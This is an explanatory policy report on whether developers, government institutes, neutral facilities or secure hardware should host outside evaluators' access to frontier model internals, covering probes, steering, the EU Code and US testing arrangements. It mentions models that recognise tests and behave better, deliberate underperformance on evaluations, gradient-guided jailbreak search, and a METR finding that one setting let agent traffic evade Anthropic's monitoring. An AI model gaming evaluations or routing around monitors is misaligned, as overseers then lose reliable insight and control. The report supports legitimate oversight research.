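# Who should host outside access to the internals of frontier AI models: the developer, a government institute or a neutral facility

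## What internals access is and where the examined model can run

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The leading American developers keep theirs closed, so customers send text to the company's servers and get text back but never receive the model itself. Outside organisations, both private and public, test these models for dangerous abilities and hidden faults, mostly from the outside, as customers use them. Internals access would let these evaluators read or change the numbers inside a model while it runs. Those numbers exist only on the computer that runs the model, and whoever operates that computer may be able to copy the model, see what the evaluator is looking for, or end the examination.

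### One prompt, from text to answer

Suppose an evaluator sends a language model the words "The Danube flows into the". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might be split into "com", "put" and "ation". The software then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. An evaluator with access at this point can read the embeddings or feed in numbers that correspond to no token, neither of which is possible by typing a prompt.

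The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the computer combines the incoming numbers with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model without the developer. The intermediate results, called activations, are specific to one prompt and disappear after the computation unless someone saves them.

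With saved activations, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. She might collect activations from a few hundred true sentences and a few hundred false ones, train the probe to tell them apart, and then apply it to the model's own answers. If it marks an answer as false, the model may be asserting something that its internal state represents as untrue. But the probe may be detecting phrasing or topic instead. One way to check is steering, in which the evaluator takes the average difference between the two sets of activations, v, and replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the answers shift in the direction she predicted, the pattern probably helps produce them. The evaluator needs only read access to use a probe, but steering requires her to modify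 a running computation, and Bucknall and Trager accordingly treat inspecting and modifying as separate kinds of access.

After the last layer the model has a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. A sampling algorithm picks the next token, here most likely "Black", adds it to the text, and the pass repeats. A log-probability is the logarithm of p, and it lets an evaluator measure rare answers without drawing many samples. If a model gives a certain one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only text needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, she can read the value, about −9.2, from a single pass,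 provided she knows which answer to look up.

Gradients come from running the model's calculation backwards. The evaluator chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from some target, and the computer works out how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, but an evaluator can also use them without altering any weights. Gradients taken with respect to the prompt's embeddings show which changes to the prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, so she can use them to guide her search for a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards). If she uses gradients to update the weights, she is fine-tuning the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

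### Three depths of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort these operations into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending prompts and examining replies, sometimes with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also include options at this level that go beyond ordinary customer access, such as versions saved during training, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off input and output filters.

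Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. The evaluator can see logits, log-probabilities, embeddings and some activations, choose the sampling algorithm, fine-tune the model on her own data, and see how the safety filters respond. White-box access gives her a full view. She can view and change activations, gradients and logits, fine-tune with her own loss function, and test the filters separately from the model. Under these definitions, the probe in the Danube example could run with grey-box access, but the steering would need white-box access.

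Other papers define the access levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) excludes fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the chain of thought as grey-box and classes custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, training data and internal documents. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that an evaluator had "grey-box access" unless they also know what it included. The definitions here are those of Charnock and colleagues.

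Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process she likes on a model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of access levels, this one permits the same techniques as full white-box access, including attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the activations, interpretability work (the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour) and fine-tuning. An evaluator can therefore in principle see everything in a model that sits on someone else's computer, so the depth of her access does not by itself determine who must hold the weights.

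### Four arrangements

Under developer hosting, the developer runs the model on the hardware and software it already uses for customers, and opens an interface through which approved evaluators can read and change internals. The weights stay where they are. The developer can see every query unless it builds the system to prevent this, and it can close the evaluator's account. Charnock and colleagues mention a variant in which evaluators work on the developer's premises.

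Government hosting gives a public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its own copy of the weights to run on its own computers. The developer cannot see the queries or switch off the copy, though it might negotiate a deletion date or, if no law requires it to share the next model, withhold that model. If outside evaluators work at the institute as guests, the institute would see their queries. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, government hosting was still a proposal. The pilots they knew of, with the two institutes and with private evaluators, had gone no further than testing through an interface, access to chains of thought, helpful-only versions and some internal documents, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company.

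A neutral host neither builds competing models nor regulates them. The working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents as a cloud service for research on model internals. It lets many researchers share one running copy of a large model, which lowers the cost for each. But NDIF serves open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so no developer has had to trust it with secret weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the facility a copy, and the facility could see researchers' queries and stop their work.

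Under the secure-hardware proposal, the model runs inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that encrypts what it holds in memory, so the machine's operator can read neither the weights nor the queries. The operator could therefore be the developer, an institute, a research facility or a commercial cloud company. The operator could still shut the machine down, and a developer that controls the decryption key could refuse to release it. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

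| Arrangement | Holds usable weights | Runs the machine | Can see the queries | Can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting | Developer only | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Government hosting | Developer and institute | Institute | Institute | Institute |
| Neutral hosting | Developer and facility | Facility | Facility | Facility |
| Secure hardware | Developer only, if the enclave holds | Any operator | Evaluator only, if the enclave holds | Operator, or whoever controls the key |

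These are pure cases. An institute could run enclaves, for instance, and would then give up its view of the weights.

### How the question arose

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes how a developer could let external researchers analyse a model's internals without giving them a copy. The developer would keep the model in the cloud, where it can limit misuse and copying, and build functions for studying the internals. Shevlane warned that researchers might still learn enough to help someone recreate the model, so the developer would have to decide whether they could study particular neurons or only the activations of whole layers. He also suggested exploring an early form of the neutral host, a central hub for such access comparable to the code-sharing site GitHub.

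Two later proposals give a neutral party a different role. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the option of letting a trusted third party decide which uses of a model to permit, a decision OpenAI made itself for GPT-3. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for researchers. Such a mediator could decide which researchers get access while the developer continued to run the model.

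In 2023 OpenAI and Google released GPT-4 and PaLM 2 through interfaces, without releasing the weights. Bucknall and Trager then studied what access outside researchers needed, by reviewing the forms of access used in published safety research and interviewing researchers. Most evaluations at the time needed little more than the ability to sample from a model, preferably after fine-tuning it, while interpretability researchers needed to inspect and modify the internals. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. These interfaces would provide logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better information about each model. The core list did not include activations or gradients. Bucknall and Trager expected these to become important if interpretability matured into a reliable way of evaluating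 models, but the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how attainable that was.

Casper and colleagues made the stronger claim that audits which see only inputs and outputs are not rigorous enough. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so an evaluator has to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets miss backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and rare failures. She also cannot tell the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues quote Google arguing the opposite when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021. Google said that input-output auditing would always verify a system's performance better than access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated. Their own argument mainly shows which techniques deeper access makes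 possible. The section on evaluators' needs covers how much those techniques find in practice.

Access in practice has lagged behind the argument for it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that third-party access "remains dependent on developer discretion". Many evaluators used the public interface or had a short period of access that rarely began more than a few weeks before release, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. They rarely if ever saw model internals. Charnock and colleagues reported in the same month that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

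Comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, suggest that access was still discretionary. One commenter noted that the evaluator METR had publicly reported receiving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards for a pre-release test. Another wrote that Apollo Research, also an evaluator, had no version of Anthropic's Fable without the strict filters on AI research. A third believed that access to unreleased models might now need government approval as well. Forum comments are weak evidence of policy, but the disputes concern versions with fewer safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues still class as black-box access.

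### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, an official text supports evaluators' access. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that covers the most capable models. The chairs who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and developers may show compliance by other means. In a statement printed with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the chairs write that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcement, including requests for access to models, from 2 August 2026.

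Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluation teams receive, whether or not they work for the developer. Signatories commit to giving these teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also commit to providing enough computing power, staff and time, and at least 20 business days is considered suitable for most evaluations. Signatories must weigh the risk to the model's security when deciding how much access is adequate.

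Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Signatories must engage such evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or unless they have searched early for qualified candidates and failed to appoint any. The evaluators need proper information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This promise makes most sense where the tests run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can then see that data.

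How far this gives a right to see internals depends on the words "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match the Code's standards for appropriate measures to three packages of access, information and time. On their reading, the minimum standard is current best practice, which means black-box access with limited information. Grey-box access corresponds to the state of the art, and white-box access goes beyond it. A signatory could then meet the Code's access requirement without showing anyone an activation, even though the appendix names activations and gradients. They concede that the text is open to interpretation and that the levels will shift as practice changes. If several developers began to offer activations routinely, the Code would presumably require more access under the same wording.

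Neither appendix names a host. For unreleased models, Appendix 4 requires signatories to keep a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in transit, and use attested secure hardware "as appropriate". Signatories must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights, and giving external evaluators the promised access does not exempt signatories from this duty. A developer could meet these terms by hosting evaluators' access in its own data centre or by sending a registered, encrypted copy of the weights to someone else's.

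## The case for developers serving the interface themselves

Most outside testing of closed models already runs on the developer's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically tested saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Under developer hosting, the company would extend that API to give access to the model's internals.

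The first argument for developers serving the interface themselves is that no one else needs a copy of the weights. The developer already has to guard its own copy, and each additional one is another place from which someone could steal them. In principle the evaluator loses little by working through an interface, because what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access allows the same techniques as holding the weights. But the interface also creates a new route to the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that remote evaluation exposes login credentials over the internet, and that a thief might use them to extract weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. The section on protecting the weights discusses how much could leak this way.

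The developer also has unreleased models that nobody else has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A developer can give outsiders access to a training checkpoint through the API it uses for released models, and they can evaluate it while training continues. Another host would have to receive each checkpoint and get it running. Even then, evaluators might struggle to confirm that the copy behaves as the model does inside the company, where staff keep changing its tools, permissions and monitoring. This argument is stronger for checkpoints and internal models than for a released model that stays the same for months.

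Finally, the developer can grant access quickly, log it and withdraw it, and its staff can explain what an evaluator is looking at. The best evidence for the last point is a pilot in March 2026, in which a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made agent traffic look as if it came from elsewhere, which made it much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot shows the value of working close to the developer's systems, but because it concerned monitoring software, it is little evidence about the value of access to activations.

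### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the industry's own account of outside testing. It describes practices among the Forum's member developers and lists three functions of outside assessments.

One kind of outside assessment is confirmation, in which assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, judge whether the tests measure what they should, or examine the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. A rerun matters most when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. It requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even the temperature setting can affect the outcome.

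For robustness, assessors use their own methods or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. For supplementation, outside experts provide skills or labour the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test. This work is less about checking the developer's claims.

Confirmation and supplementation start from the developer's own tests, tools and staff, so they work well when the developer is the host. Robustness fits less easily, because the developer must support methods it did not choose.

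In its report, the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected. It also wants them to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. Both principles favour keeping the model with the developer. The report gives less support to an internals interface. For open-ended testing, the Forum considers a representative version of the model and existing documentation potentially sufficient, perhaps with a version that has had limited safety training, and all of that counts as black-box access. The report comes from companies with an obvious interest in deciding what outsiders see.

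### One request, from login to result

Suppose an evaluator wants to train the truth probe from the previous section on an unreleased model. She has 600 sentences, half of them true, and needs the activations they produce at layer 40. No standard design exists for such an interface, so the following is an illustration. It draws on safeguards that Charnock and colleagues list for evaluators working on site: narrow permissions, activity logs, rapid revocation of access and screening of whatever leaves the company.

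She signs in from a laptop that the developer issued and manages. The server checks her identity and issues a credential that works only for this project. The credential expires after a few hours, whereas ordinary access keys can remain valid for months after a leak.

An outside researcher's request specifies the checkpoint, the operation (reading activations), the layer, the token positions and the sentences. The server compares each entry with a list of approved operations that she and the developer agreed on beforehand. If the list covers layers 30 to 50 and she asks for layer 60, the server rejects the request and shows which limit she exceeded.

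An approved request goes to a machine that holds the weights. Serving software does not normally save activations, and it may split a large model across many chips, leaving one layer's activations in pieces on several of them. The developer's engineers therefore have to add code that collects the pieces at layer 40, joins them and copies them out. For steering, similar code would add the vector αv before the next layer starts. This code depends on details of the serving stack, which is the main technical reason to think the developer is best placed to build the interface.

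The filter then limits how much data the evaluator can take away. Suppose the layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, each number takes two bytes, and the 600 sentences average 20 tokens. The activations for every token then total 600 × 20 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 240 megabytes. If the evaluator needs only the last token of each sentence, the total is 12 megabytes. If she trains the probe on the developer's machine and takes away one score per sentence, it is little more than a kilobyte. Software can enforce these limits by checking the type and size of each result. Smaller results give less material to anyone trying to copy the model, but they also make it harder for her to notice that the probe has learned to detect phrasing instead of truth.

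The server then logs who made the request, the checkpoint and operation involved, and how much data left the server. If her activity departs from the agreed work, staff can cancel her credential at once. The log does not need to contain her sentences, but she would have to trust the developer to keep the promise in the EU Code about test inputs when the work runs on its own machines.

### A fixed menu or the evaluator's own code

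The interface in this example offers a fixed menu of operations. The developer reviews each one once, knows what kind of result it can produce, and can automate the checks. But the evaluator can use only the operations on the menu. If she invents a probe that compares activations across layers in an unusual way, she has to wait for the developer to add it.

A developer could instead let an outside researcher run her own program beside the weights, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with no internet connection. This comes close to de facto white-box access, and she can change her method in an afternoon. But the output is hard to check, because a program that can read the weights can also disguise them as results. A size limit offers only partial protection, so someone may have to inspect both the code and its output, which takes time and exposes her method to the developer.

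The developer could offer a few basic operations, such as reading a layer, adding a vector and computing a gradient, and let an outside researcher combine them freely without direct access to the weights. The researcher could also give the developer a finished test to run on its own checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a way to begin early pilots, before evaluators inspect training directly. It requires little new access, but the developer sees the whole test and reports the result.

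An outside researcher could also work on the developer's premises, running her own code and studying the raw output on a company machine. The developer would then screen only what she takes away. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where the other side's experts read source code on the owner's secured computers. They take no copies, and every inspection is logged.

### Evaluators inside the company

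An embedded evaluator, who works on site at the developer, can also interview staff, attend meetings and read internal records. In September 2026, Anthropic publicly committed to this form of developer hosting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team whether or not other companies did. Charnock and colleagues report that the team would have "ongoing access", desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access.

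On 18 September a coalition of testing organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want all frontier developers to embed evaluators, on five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. The developer should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
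- Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, subject only to time-limited redaction for reasons such as security and privacy.
- The developer should not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators need funding that survives such findings.
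- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This covers systems, data, tools and physical spaces, and private conversations with relevant staff.

The fifth condition sets the depth of access. The other four mainly limit a host's influence over its guests. The section on independence covers that problem, along with disputes over publication. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, so they do not endorse developer hosting as the only arrangement.

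Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site makes deep access safer, because the developer can rely on managed devices, escorts and locked review rooms. But visitors may also overhear conversations or see unrelated projects, a risk that a remote interface avoids. Physical separation helps, as does a contractual waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strict enough terms, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

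Companies in other industries already host outsiders for long periods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors maintain a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These precedents show that a company can do this without losing control of its secrets. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the company sets the terms, because these inspectors work for the government and are there by law, while evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI come by invitation.

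### Access parity

Once the parties agree on hosting, they must still decide what the evaluator may do with the model. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, a policy post that Apollo Research wrote with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and published in May 2026, proposes "access parity" as one answer. Outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators used on the model, or a functional equivalent. The developer could refuse if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would serve equally well.

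A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed internal representations linked to that recognition, and some forms of misbehaviour became more common. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot repeat the experiment. Apollo Research proposes that developers with such a technique give outsiders a "steerable endpoint", a version of the interface that lets them apply the same suppression. It also wants evaluators to receive activations by default when they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them.

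Parity is easier to provide when the developer hosts, because the tools already exist on its serving stack. The company has found the right vectors for this model and written the code that applies them, so it mainly needs to admit another user. A different host would have to obtain or rebuild both. It is also harder for a developer to call steering technically impractical after publishing results that depend on it. However, the post does not require developer hosting and says only that sensitive work could take place in "protected and isolated evaluation environments".

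Parity's weakness is that it depends on the developer's own diligence. If a company's staff never look inside a model, parity doesn't entitle outsiders to look either. Apollo Research therefore adds a minimum that applies regardless: unedited chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. The access outsiders get also depends on which employees they are compared with. Anthropic's offer uses its internal risk-assessment teams as the standard, and the open letter refers to senior staff who do comparable assessments. Charnock and colleagues would also allow comparison with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend and are more likely to work with activations than someone who writes test questions.

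*Model access for third-parties* uses "model access parity" differently, to mean that outside organisations can use models about as good as the developer's best internal ones to speed up their own work. An evaluator with this kind of parity could still be limited to seeing a model's text.

### What OpenAI's outside assessors receive

OpenAI has since started a programme that includes some work on internals. Its announcement of 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four outside assessors. The terms below come from that announcement, as quoted by an AI blogger in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and from two assessors' statements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

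| Assessor | Task | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, staff, tools and computing power |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and help align models | Interpretability researchers who analyse model internals with Goodfire's own platform |
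| METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's recorded behaviour in training and tests, and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site reviewing those tests |

Of the four, only Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, has a task that OpenAI describes as analysing internals. In that description, OpenAI does not say whether Goodfire's researchers may only read activations or may also steer the model, or which models they can examine. Apollo's "tools" might include something similar, but this is unclear from the published terms. An outsider therefore cannot yet tell from these documents whether OpenAI offers white-box access in the sense used here.

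Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although the company will publish some of what it learns. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this looks more like supplementation than an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI. If so, the work may be useful, but it would be hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

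The programme as a whole falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes it but concludes that it does not amount to employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and Apollo Research refers to "scoped rules of access". Still, until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo and METR will now also examine monitoring records and checkpoints from training, under agreements signed two months after Altman's pledge. This supports the claim that a willing developer can widen access quickly.

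### A different interface at every developer

If every developer serves its own interface, each may build a different one, and some may build none. An evaluator who wants to run the same truth probe on models from four companies might get full activations from one, only the probe's scores from another, only log-probabilities from a third, and only text from the fourth. She would have to rewrite the test for each company and could not run it at all at the fourth. If results differed, she might not know whether the models or the interfaces caused the difference. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a version of this problem in ordinary testing, where its members often differ in their aims and methods, and assessors' results are difficult to compare without technical standards for evaluating capabilities.

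Defenders of developer hosting can reply that companies could share an interface while each hosts its own models. Developers could agree on a short list of operations, with the same names and formats, and each implement them on its own hardware. An evaluator would then need to write a test only once, as long as it allowed for differences in the models' size and structure. Contracts could be standardized too. Charnock and colleagues recommend common templates so that the parties need not draft each agreement from scratch, and the AI Evaluator Forum says its standard terms, AEF-1, have seen early adoption. These terms govern how an evaluation is conducted, so a technical standard for reading activations would have to be developed separately.

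Developers may also come to need secure interfaces themselves. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to rely less over time on trusting their employees and more on systems that stay safe even if an adversary gains an employee's access. A company that builds such a system for its staff could extend it to outsiders at a lower cost. The commenter adds that if there were, say, one outside user for every five employees with access, the total risk need not rise much, but cautions that this forecast about incentives does not guarantee anyone access.

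These replies address incompatible interfaces better than missing ones. A shared standard makes it easier to offer internals access, but a developer that prefers to limit outsiders to prompts and responses can ignore it. Apollo Research looks to governments to address this, either through guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under the EU Code or through the evaluation standards they apply when they buy AI systems. Without such rules, evaluators can examine the internals only of models whose developers agree to open them.

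## The case for a government institute holding a copy of the weights

Of the possible hosts, only a government can legally require developers to give outsiders access to the internals of their models and fine those that refuse. If the government also holds its own copy of the weights, it no longer needs the developer's day-to-day cooperation.

An institute with a copy of the weights could try any technique on the model and return to it later. If researchers invented a better test for deception, the institute could run it on an older model, even one the developer had withdrawn. If the developer hosted access instead, the evaluator would have to ask it to bring the old model back.

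American agencies have had to depend on developers' permission to use frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the White House was still negotiating for access. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, did not.

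Parts of the NSA later temporarily lost access to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The interruption arose from an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, which has since lifted the restrictions. A copy on the NSA's own machines would have kept running, but the agency might still have needed the administration's consent to use it, which weakens the episode as evidence for custody.

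### Classified tests

The argument for government custody is strongest when the test is secret. An NSA tester who wants to know whether a model could break into a particular military network has to give the model details of that network. If the developer hosts the model, those details and every follow-up prompt go to the company's servers. The company could hire cleared staff and build a classified data centre to receive them, but it would still learn what the test was and could train its next model to pass.

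Work on a model's internals can also involve secret information. To train a probe that detects whether a model knows how to build a certain weapon, an evaluator needs correct and incorrect technical statements, and the correct ones may be secret. The activations are sensitive too, since someone who has them can sometimes reconstruct part of the text that produced them. If the model runs on an institute's classified network, the statements, activations and results all stay there. The staff who handle them have passed background checks and can go to prison for leaking them.

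Strictly, this argument is about where the computer is located, and a company could install its model in a government facility while keeping control of the software. The institute could then work in secret, but it would still need the company's permission to look inside the model or to keep it after the tests.

### The US framework of August 2026

The current American arrangement rests on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It required several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to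 other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House did not publish the result. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House told major developers in August that the programme leaves out open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the administration was promoting American open models at the same time.

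Nothing public shows that the programme involves copies of weights. The order refers to "access" and never mentions weights. It requires safeguards for intellectual property and against insider threats, which would make sense for either a copy or a login to an unreleased model. Defense One explains that "access" could mean a service that the company controls, a version installed in a government environment, or access for testing the security of classified networks. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

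Even if developers sent the weights, a 30-day limit would remove much of the benefit. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, barely more than the EU Code's 20. The agency would spend some of that time installing the model and checking that it ran correctly. If it then had to delete its copy, it could not run a better test on the model later.

Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency might not tell them what it concluded.

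On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page voluntary agreement on controls inside the companies, overseen by their boards and outside auditors. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the terms in Mascellino's account gives the government a copy of a model or changes the 30-day window. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so the accord hardly looks like a step towards government custody.

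### What the institutes and the Commission can demand

CAISI, the civilian testing body, works under voluntary agreements with companies. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 and later renegotiated their terms. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations before a model's release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That is a substantial record of testing, but removing a model's safeguards does not give testers access to its internals.

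The UK AI Security Institute also tests closed models by agreement with their developers. Both institutes have cleared staff and government backing, but they still need developers' permission to test these models. Holding a copy of the weights is attractive because it would remove that need.

The European Commission has a stronger legal position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and must state its reasons and set a deadline. A company that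 fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that a copy of them is an "appropriate technical means" when an interface is too limited. A company could reply that EU law requires proportionate measures, and that an evaluator with de facto white-box access can run the same tests without a copy. The company's argument looks stronger as long as its interface is good, so Article 92 may do more to make developers build good interfaces than to get the Commission a copy of the weights.

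A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to requiring companies to hand over weights. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part. The department could request materials including code, training data and model weights, and companies would have to supply whatever it requested. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Trump's June order, by contrast, expressly gave agencies no authority to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

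### Models and software already in government hands

A government site already runs a closed frontier model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. A machine on such a network cannot send prompts to a company's public servers, so the weights have to be on site.

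A leading developer, then, will let its weights leave its data centres if the site is secure enough and the company has something to gain. But the laboratories use the model as a tool for research and do not study the model itself. OpenAI also said that the partners would review uses selectively and that its own cleared researchers would advise on safety, so a developer can keep some influence over a copy through the contract. A developer may be less willing to give a copy to an institute whose job is to find faults in the model.

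The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, has long tested software that its developers keep secret. In its face-recognition tests, developers submit compiled programs, with their trained networks inside, and NIST runs them on its own computers. Developers never see the test photographs, which come from sources such as visa applications and police records, so they cannot tune their programs to the test.

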